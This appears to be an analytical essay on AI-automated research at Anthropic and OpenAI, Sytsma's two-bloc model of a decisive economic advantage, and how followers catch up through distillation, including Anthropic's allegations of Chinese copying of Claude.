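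Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses a model with an elasticity of one. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives its formula:

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, ten times the labor produces about 3.5 times the progress, and it takes about 66 times the labor to produce ten times the progress.

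There is little evidence on the elasticity. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which means AI labor could largely replace compute. The estimate fell to roughly zero when they accounted for the fact that informative experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. The same data therefore support either an intelligence explosion or a hard limit from compute, depending on how large useful experiments have to be.

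Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute experiments need and shorten training runs, as they have in the past. This would help with a second obstacle, the months it can take to train each new generation of models. Better algorithms help most if small experiments predict what happens in large models, which they don't always do.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which Anthropic asked its agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and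 the scoring method.

Developers also have to pay for automated research. OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth were each using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is about $150,000 a year for the median researcher and at least $1.75m for each of the heaviest users. If compute is the main limit, having more chips could matter more than automating research first. A follower with as much hardware as Google could then catch up with a leader that had better software.

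### How fast Anthropic is improving

Most of the public evidence on automated research comes from Anthropic. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In a note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold increase still implies that individual engineers work more than twice as fast.

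Claude has improved most at tasks with a clear goal. When Anthropic asked its models to speed up a small training program, Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments where a researcher had made a poor decision and asked its models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.5. Because Anthropic picked only moments when people went wrong, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

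Staff estimates of how much AI helps are much larger. In March, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much. By October, staff using the best internal model put the gain at around twelvefold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such estimates can be too high because people use AI for extra tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. METR (2026) pointed this out when it designed a survey to measure time saved separately from value produced. Experiments can instead understate the speed-up. METR's (2026) trial with software developers probably did, because 30 to 50 percent of them held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

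In September, Anthropic published an automation index, which estimates the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, though Anthropic's own models did the rating. The company also reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

Two months later, METR appeared to find that. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent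 interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The two findings are compatible. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5 in September, and it later rose to 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The interval around that figure extends down to 1.5. The baselines also differ. The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which is harder to meet than doubling the average rate of a particular period.

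Sources still disagree about how early the acceleration began. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public version of that August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review.

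### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster, and it attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, with wide uncertainty. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index also favours tasks that are easy to verify, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

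If AI is responsible for doubling the pace of progress, it must be making researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She uses a range of two to three to allow for other causes of the acceleration. She also assumes that labor and experiment compute matter about equally, so labor has to increase by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. Staff report similar gains, but METR treats those reports as very weak evidence, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

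Tadepalli argues that more compute for research explains much of the acceleration. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, and the extra chips would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule this out, since compute for experiments can grow separately. But Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives rather than observing them.

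The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests an older cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, perhaps because the same technique reached Anthropic about a year after OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and also linked it to reasoning models.

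The apparent speedup also depends on how the trend is drawn. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) showed in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR's chart fits well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Anthropic's progress has clearly sped up, but the public evidence doesn't establish how much of the speedup is due to AI.

What followers can do about a leader's speed-up depends on its cause. They could copy a training technique or pay for more experiments, but a speed-up that came from a better model would be harder to match without such a model. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) report in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. They also report that Anthropic removed evidence about whether its growth could be continuously accelerating.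 If it were, a follower that stayed the same number of months behind would face a growing capability gap. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident in that assessment.

### Evidence from OpenAI

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

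In OpenAI's later figures, the length of real research tasks that its systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected from benchmarks. Ramez Naam, who examined the figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks consist of tidy tasks with checkable answers, while real research is messier.

Naam's finding doesn't contradict METR's, which is limited to well-specified tasks, but it is a reason to doubt that twice the progress on an index means twice the progress in research ability. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd writes that Anthropic's index probably contains more coding and independent work than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. He therefore considers Anthropic's the better guide to an early feedback loop.

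### Whether the leaders have pulled away

Faster progress at one company doesn't necessarily mean that its lead has grown. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and held the top score for most of the period that followed, but Anthropic then sped up by a similar amount and caught up. This looks more like a follower repeating the leader's acceleration than one developer pulling away from the rest.

The most recent public scores support the same reading for the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI. Between 2 August and 26 November, the highest score on Epoch AI's index rose at about 36 points a year, compared with the recent average of 14. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but the two companies were tied at the end of this faster rise.

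The gap between the leader and developers further back may have widened. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the highest-scoring Chinese model in August, was about five points behind the record that month and nearly 17 points behind by late November. At the earlier pace, 17 points is about 14 months of progress, although the record had passed Kimi K3's score less than nine months before. Alibaba has since released a new model, so the gap could narrow somewhat within weeks.

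Secrecy could make future gaps last longer. According to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), it is plausible that companies are keeping advances in AI algorithms confidential. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts to METR's report by saying that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic evidently thinks that its rivals don't know everything behind its speed-up and could use the missing information. Rivals might still find the methods themselves or learn from the leader's released models.

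Public scores also leave out unreleased models. METR's data included three such models from Anthropic, which finished training between July and October and did much to raise METR's estimate. Without similar access to unreleased models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers, nobody can tell whether Anthropic's models put it ahead or its rivals had equivalents.

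## Deployment and revenue as feedback: a two-bloc model

A lead can also grow through the wider economy. A developer with better AI can sell more of it, learn from how customers use it and spend the income on more hardware. None of this requires AI to do research, so a leader could get further ahead even if automated research proved disappointing.

Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models these feedbacks mathematically, with two blocs, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can replace human workers at any task. The leader has a "decisive economic advantage" when its advantages reinforce each other, so that the income gap keeps widening and the follower can't realistically close it in time. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, it concerns income rather than power over rivals, and a bloc could have it without trying to dominate anybody.

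### The gaps and how they feed each other

Sytsma tracks three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap (x) is how much better the leader's technology is, the deployment gap (z) is how much more its economy uses AI, and the hardware gap (h) is how much more capacity it has to run AI. Together they determine the income gap (y). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, not a number of months. At 0 the blocs are equal, at 0.5 the leader is 65 percent ahead, and at 4.6 it is ahead by a factor of 100.

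Three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. The three λ terms describe how each gap changes if nothing else affects it. A negative value means the gap shrinks as the follower copies and invests. With λ₁ at −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves every five years.

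The remaining terms link the gaps. Wider use of AI improves it (β), but only as far as there is hardware to run it. Better technology leads to wider use (ρ), and a hardware shortage slows that spread (τ). Extra income pays for extra hardware (μ).

If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, the income gap is x + z. If they respond slowly, the same lead in technology and deployment produces only 70 percent of that gap at first, and the rest follows as the leader builds up other capital. When hardware is scarce, h replaces z in both cases.

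### Three routes to a widening gap

The most direct route is self-reinforcing research (λ₁ > 0). Better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up, so the technology gap widens by itself.

A gap can also widen when λ₁ is negative, if the leader learns enough from deployment. Better AI spreads further through the economy, and that wider use improves it again. With plenty of hardware, this loop outweighs the follower's catching up when

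βρ > λ₁λ₂

If both gaps shrink at 20 percent a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, so β and ρ of 0.3 each would be enough, because their product is 0.09.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can instead reinvest its income. More income buys more hardware, which allows more deployment, which improves the technology and raises income again. The condition becomes

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

With the technology and hardware gaps both shrinking at 20 percent a year and μ at 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.02, and a β of 0.3 is again enough because it makes the left-hand side 0.03. But a μ of 0.1 means a country puts about 10 percent of its output into AI infrastructure, which Sytsma compares to a wartime mobilization. The lower end of the range for μ, 0.003, is based on worldwide cloud spending of roughly $410bn a year in late 2025. Even this year's planned spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft is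 less than 1 percent of world output. With μ that low, the reinvestment loop works only if the follower catches up much more slowly than in the example.

Both routes depend on β. If AI doesn't get better by being used, βρ and βμ are both zero and the gaps close, however much the leader earns. Sytsma had no data on β and tried values from 0 to 1. β is probably low if Goldstein and Salib are right that reinforcement learning has made user data less important. But the equations leave out any direct effect of hardware on research, so in the model extra chips for training and experiments don't improve the leader's technology. That probably makes the reinvestment route look weaker than it is.

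### Where the self-reinforcing term comes from

Sytsma drew λ₁ from a range of −0.30 to 0.50. The lower end comes from studies of how fast research loses its value. The upper end is derived from Eth and Davidson's guess that automated research could cut the doubling time of AI software from six months to one or two months, which Forethought presents as a speculative ballpark figure.

A six-month doubling time is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. If automation made progress four times as fast, the leader would gain an extra (4 − 1) × 1.4, or 4.2, each year. Sytsma assumes that half of this matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the remainder survives as a lasting gap after the follower has copied what it can:

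λ₁ = 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

Sytsma rounds this figure down to 0.50. The half has some empirical support, since better algorithms account for roughly 40 to 60 percent of progress at the frontier. The quarter is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. The table changes only that number. The last column shows how many draws would favor self-reinforcement if the range still began at −0.30.

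| Share of the speed-up that survives copying | Highest λ₁ | Time for the technology gap to double | Draws of λ₁ above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.11 | 6.6 years | 26 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.21 | 3.3 years | 41 percent |
| 25 percent (Sytsma) | 0.53 | 1.3 years | 64 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.05 | 0.7 years | 78 percent |

The share could be higher than a quarter. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying will fall sharply once AIs do the research, because no humans will know the important secrets. This is plausible for a fully automated laboratory, but people still direct the research at every developer today.

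A more basic problem is that the formula calculates a speed-up that adds a fixed amount to the gap each year, whereas λ₁ multiplies the existing gap. Suppose the leader starts 28 percent ahead (a gap of 0.25) and nothing else affects the technology gap. If the gap grows by a fixed 0.5 a year, the leader is about 16 times ahead after five years and 190 times ahead after ten. If it grows continuously at a rate of half its own size per year, the leader is about 21 times ahead after five years and 10¹⁶ times ahead after ten. The two versions give similar results at first but very different ones by year ten, and Sytsma's results cover twenty years.

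Even if λ₁ is positive, the follower may not be falling further behind in time. The technology gap can grow exponentially while the follower stays a fixed number of months behind the leader.

A single constant can't distinguish that case from one where the follower's research never speeds up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a more recent model of a leader and a follower that starts six months behind, handles this better by separating what the follower discovers itself from what it picks up from the leader.

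The strength of the feedback is uncertain even within one developer. In July, METR (2026) published a note by two of its researchers, who had modeled self-improving AI with seven other economists. They thought the most uncertain link was how much improvements in models speed up algorithmic progress. They couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, but they also listed several bottlenecks that could stop one early.

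### What happened in the simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing most parameters at random from wide ranges. The runs covered four lengths of head start, each with fast and slow investment. A run counted as extreme if the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. If a leader that rich spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would have to spend its entire income for ten years to match one year of that spending.

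| Head start | Gaps close, fast investment | Gaps close, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often gaps closed. This is because, in the equations, the feedbacks determine whether a gap eventually widens, and the head start determines only how large the gap is when the feedbacks begin to dominate.

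In the remaining runs, the feedbacks favored the leader but the income gap stayed below a hundredfold. The average income ratio in these runs was only 1.3 after twenty years. A bloc with 30 percent more income than its rival doesn't dominate it in any ordinary sense, so the number of runs in which gaps widen is a poor measure of how often a follower drops out of contention.

Self-reinforcing research was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme runs, or 96 percent. Of the other 82, reinvestment in hardware drove 80 and learning from deployment drove two. In a Substack summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing research and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

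Learning from deployment was rarely the final driver, because the leader usually ran short of hardware as its deployment grew, and the much slower reinvestment loop then determined what happened. The condition for learning from deployment is itself easy to meet. Even at the fastest catch-up rate in Sytsma's ranges, βρ has to exceed only 0.108, which it does in about 65 percent of random draws.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

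The low share of runs in which gaps closed mostly reflects the range Sytsma chose for λ₁. Sytsma drew λ₁ uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the draws were above zero. Any positive value guarantees that the gaps widen eventually, because nothing in the other ranges is strong enough to cancel it. The results are therefore not good evidence that the chance of extreme dominance is roughly even.

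Comparing runs with and without self-reinforcing research is more informative. An even draw would give about 2,500 runs with self-reinforcing research (a positive λ₁), and 1,942 of those (78 percent) ended with a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λ₁, only 82 (about 5 percent) did. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance of self-reinforcement as strong as Sytsma's could combine those rates to get a 13 percent chance of a hundredfold gap, compared with 51 percent across all simulations.

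Even these rates depend on the other ranges, several of which have no evidence behind them. Sytsma also drew every parameter independently, though in reality they are probably related. A bloc that turns its income into hardware quickly may also be good at putting AI to use. Sytsma says the results show which kinds of feedback produce which outcomes, and doesn't present them as forecasts. The simulations are fairly convincing on that narrower claim. Without self-reinforcing research, a follower in this model rarely falls a hundredfold behind within twenty years.

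### Whether the follower can stop it

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do about a growing gap. He reran each extreme run from the point where the leader's income first reached five times the follower's, this time with a policy in place. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which slows its research and deployment. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards and purchasing rules.

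| Policy | Extreme gaps averted, with self-reinforcing research | Extreme gaps averted, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to avert the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing research and 6.9 years without it. The gap counts as averted if it stayed below a hundredfold until year twenty, so the follower could still have ended up thirty or forty times poorer than the leader.

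The poor results against self-reinforcing research depend partly on how large an effect Sytsma gave the policy. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06, while the draws went as high as 0.50, so the policy can stop self-reinforcement only where that was already weak. A blockade that deprived the leader of most of its research chips might do far more, but the simulations provide no evidence of how much a real policy would achieve. The 93 percent figure also comes from only about 80 runs.

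Acting earlier helped most when research was self-reinforcing. In that case, strong denial averted about a quarter of extreme gaps if the follower began soon enough. The evidence is mixed for Sytsma's conclusion that timing matters more than strength. When research was not self-reinforcing, strong denial worked about equally well at a range of early starting points, and only weaker denial became much less effective with delay.

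It is also unclear how a follower would carry out such a policy. Today, the leading bloc uses export controls to restrict the follower, not the other way around. A bloc with a fifth of its rival's income would need to control something the leader couldn't replace. Sytsma doesn't model what the policy would cost or how the leader would retaliate.

### What the model leaves out

Sytsma lists many simplifications. One is that the feedbacks keep the same strength throughout, although copying may become more rewarding as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if it does, gaps would widen in fewer cases, and some that grow without limit in the model would settle at a very large but finite size. The model also assumes that AI can replace people at everything, which has a less predictable effect. In an appendix, Sytsma lets human labor remain useful and finds that dominance is still possible, but that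 its timing and size depend on how much AI each bloc already uses.

The model's other simplifications could favour either side. The blocs don't trade goods with each other, research never produces a sudden breakthrough, and a single variable represents chips, data centres and electricity. The model also assumes that AI systems do what their operators want, so it doesn't cover a leader that loses control of its AI or slows down to avoid losing control.

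Sytsma also leaves out governments' choices, including whether the leading bloc would want to dominate, and measures income rather than military strength. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes a similar argument that depends on intent. If growth kept accelerating after AI matched people at everything, the leading country could eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to do so.

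The model's most important limitation for predicting the number of competitors is that it always has exactly two blocs. It can show whether the follower stays in contention, but a third bloc can never enter, and the two can't split or form alliances. It also doesn't specify how many developers each bloc has, so a follower that keeps pace could contain one national champion or ten companies.

The same feedbacks are probably weaker between companies in one bloc. A company can hire its rival's researchers and rent the same data centres, so technology should spread faster than it does between blocs. It can also raise money from outside investors, as Anthropic did in November, so its hardware spending doesn't depend only on its revenue. An American developer could therefore stay close to the American leader under conditions that would leave another bloc far behind.

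## Distillation and open weights as routes to catching up

Followers can copy some of the leader's discoveries. In Sytsma's model, the size of the gap depended heavily on how much of the leader's speed-up remained after copying, which Sytsma assumed was a quarter. The real share depends on what followers can get from the leader's models, either by training on the models' answers or by obtaining the models.

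### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student gains some of the teacher's abilities. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. A company can also distill another company's model, because anyone who can use a model can collect its outputs.

The follower sends the teacher a large set of prompts, such as programming problems, and selects which answers to keep. It can run code and discard whatever fails, or use another model to grade essays. It then trains the student on the remaining prompts and answers, adjusting the student's parameters (the numbers inside the model) until the student is likely to produce the same answers.

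A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the student is from its target. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced the standard approach in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), and people usually write the loss as

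L = α × T² × Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + (1 − α) × (−ln q_correct)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. The sum is zero when the two match for every token and positive otherwise. If the teacher gives three possible tokens 70, 20 and 10 percent and the student gives them 50, 30 and 20 percent, the sum is about 0.085. The last term trains the student to predict the correct token in ordinary training data, and α sets the balance between the two goals. T is a "temperature". Setting it above 1 evens out both sets of probabilities in the sum, so the student also learns from the teacher's less likely choices. The factor T² keeps this from weakening the teacher's influence.

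Companies that sell access to a model usually return only text, without the full list of probabilities. The follower then has to use a simpler loss:

L = −Σ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This adds up a penalty for each token yₜ of the teacher's answer, which is larger the less probable the student rated that token given the prompt x and the answer so far. With unlimited answers, training on this penalty would give the same result as matching the teacher's probabilities directly. But each answer shows only the tokens the teacher sampled, so the student needs more data to learn the same thing.

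The teacher's part of the standard loss is smallest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, and the same is true of the simpler loss when there are enough answers. Discarding wrong answers can make the student slightly better than the teacher, but copying alone mostly lets a follower match the model it copies, and the follower needs to do its own research to overtake it.

### What a student learns

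Distillation transfers reasoning ability well. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported using R1, its model that reasons at length before answering, to prepare about 800,000 training examples for a much smaller model, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen. After training on these examples, Qwen solved 72.6 percent of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning instead, it solved 47 percent.

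The student may not need many examples. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google model. Its score on the 30 AIME problems rose from 8 to 15. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected gave a score of only 16. The smaller set probably worked almost as well because Qwen already had most of the mathematical knowledge and learned from the examples how to use it.

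Knowledge that the student lacks is harder to copy. A student can learn a fact from its teacher only if the fact appears in an answer, and no set of prompts covers everything a large model knows. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style well enough to impress human raters, but barely improved on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. DeepSeek's student was also further behind R1 on graduate-level science questions (62.1 against 71.5 percent) than on contest mathematics.

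A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up traits that don't appear in those outputs. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model also came to prefer owls, but only when both had started from the same base model. A company copying a rival's model starts from a different base, so its model can probably learn only what the rival's answers show.

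### What American developers and officials allege

Most of the public figures on distillation by Chinese companies come from Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million unauthorized exchanges with Claude. The three allegedly focused on Claude's strongest skills: coding, using software tools, and reasoning through long tasks. Anthropic said DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which provides the reward that reinforcement learning needs. A developer that is behind can therefore use a stronger model for reinforcement learning as well as for imitation.

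Anthropic's claims have since grown. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reported the accusation against Alibaba, and in September Anthropic published far larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The September figures in this table are from Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude*, which says Anthropic named seven Chinese developers.

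| Anthropic's claim | Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million, May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 12.1 million, in about two weeks |

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their users' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own. This would have given the companies realistic prompts as well as good answers. In one case involving almost 300,000 questions, Moonshot mostly used Claude Opus, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*.

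OpenAI also told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, and later accused people associated with Moonshot of doing the same. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios offered no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials had found "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, but his department didn't explain what these were.

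Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's enterprise business, attributed the performance to original changes in the model's architecture. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted to suppress Chinese AI companies.

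Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and high counts would support its argument that distillation makes export controls look less effective than they are. But the detail in its reports, including the activity it traced to particular researchers, makes it hard to believe that nothing happened. Companies outside China also distill competitors' models. Elon Musk has said that his company distilled OpenAI's models when it developed Grok, and that this is common in the industry.

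### How much of Kimi K3 came from Claude

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier model with published weights. Moonshot employee Randy Xian mocked US claims of IP theft by pointing out that Fable had gone public on 1 July, which left 15 days to train K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his reply and other researchers' criticism of the claims. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, which promotes open AI research, also thought two weeks was too short to generate the data, train a model and release it.

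That argument has two gaps. Fable first came out in June and was re-released on 1 July, so Moonshot may have had somewhat longer. More importantly, Moonshot didn't need Fable. By Epoch AI's scores, the best models had passed K3's level in early March, and Anthropic says it caught Moonshot using earlier versions of Claude before February. K3 could contain a lot from those earlier versions even if it contains nothing from Fable.

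There is some direct evidence of this. Ryan Greenblatt found that K3 introduced itself as Claude in a significant share of answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that the training data included text from Claude, but it is weak evidence of how much K3 learned from that text. Some of the text could have come from web pages where people had posted Claude's answers.

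The amounts of data suggest that distillation affected the later stages of training much more than the earlier ones. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then refine particular skills in post-training. If each of Moonshot's 23 million alleged exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 46 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the 20 trillion that Huang Zhenxin gave as an example of a training set's size. That would add very little to pretraining but would be a huge dataset for post-training, where 1,000 examples had been enough to improve Qwen's mathematics.

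Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks distillation is becoming less important because models near the frontier need sophisticated reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute. Dir.bg's *Разследване* relays his view and Hancock's from TechCrunch. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and strongly criticized K3's release, also acknowledged that distillation couldn't account for K3's performance. Zvi's *On Kimi K3* says distillation clearly contributed but explains nowhere near all of that performance. He notes that on a preliminary, unofficial estimate, K3's Epoch score fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend, so a sudden theft from Fable isn't needed to explain it. The trend itself may depend on distillation, though, since the alleged copying began well before K3.

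### What happened when copying became harder

How followers fare without distillation is a better test of how much it helps them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about unauthorized copying in April 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since improved their defences. Those defences have slowed both Moonshot and Z.ai, people familiar with the companies told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because of the defences.

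If these accounts are right, distillation had been saving the two companies time. But the sources are anonymous, and neither company responded to Reuters. American chip restrictions could also cause further delays, which would make it harder to separate the effects of chips and distillation. Z.ai released a smaller model in late November and said a new design let it match models about three or four times as large. If so, the company can still make progress through its own research.

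Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that defences against distillation mainly slow the post-training behind intermediate releases, while limits on compute would affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. This fits the experiments, in which distillation improved the reasoning of models that already had a good base.

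The Reuters report also shows how hard it is for any one developer to prevent copying. One source said that Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Claude and OpenAI's models became harder to use. A follower's distance from the frontier therefore depends on the best model that *any* company leaves accessible. Two careful leaders can't do much to hold a follower back if a third developer close behind them has weaker defences.

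### Using the leader's model to build the next one

A follower can also use the leader's model to do research. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the estimate of compute bottlenecks, used this possibility to question the common view that self-improving AI would entrench whoever developed it first. Suppose that a leader's first-generation model helps to build a second, which helps to build a third. A fast follower could then use the third generation to build a fourth, without having built the second or third itself. It could even take the lead after spending much less on research.

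If the second, third and fourth generations cost $5bn, $10bn and $20bn to develop, the leader would pay $35bn for all three and the follower would pay $20bn for the last one. This route also avoids the main limitation of distillation, because a model used as a researcher can help build a better model.

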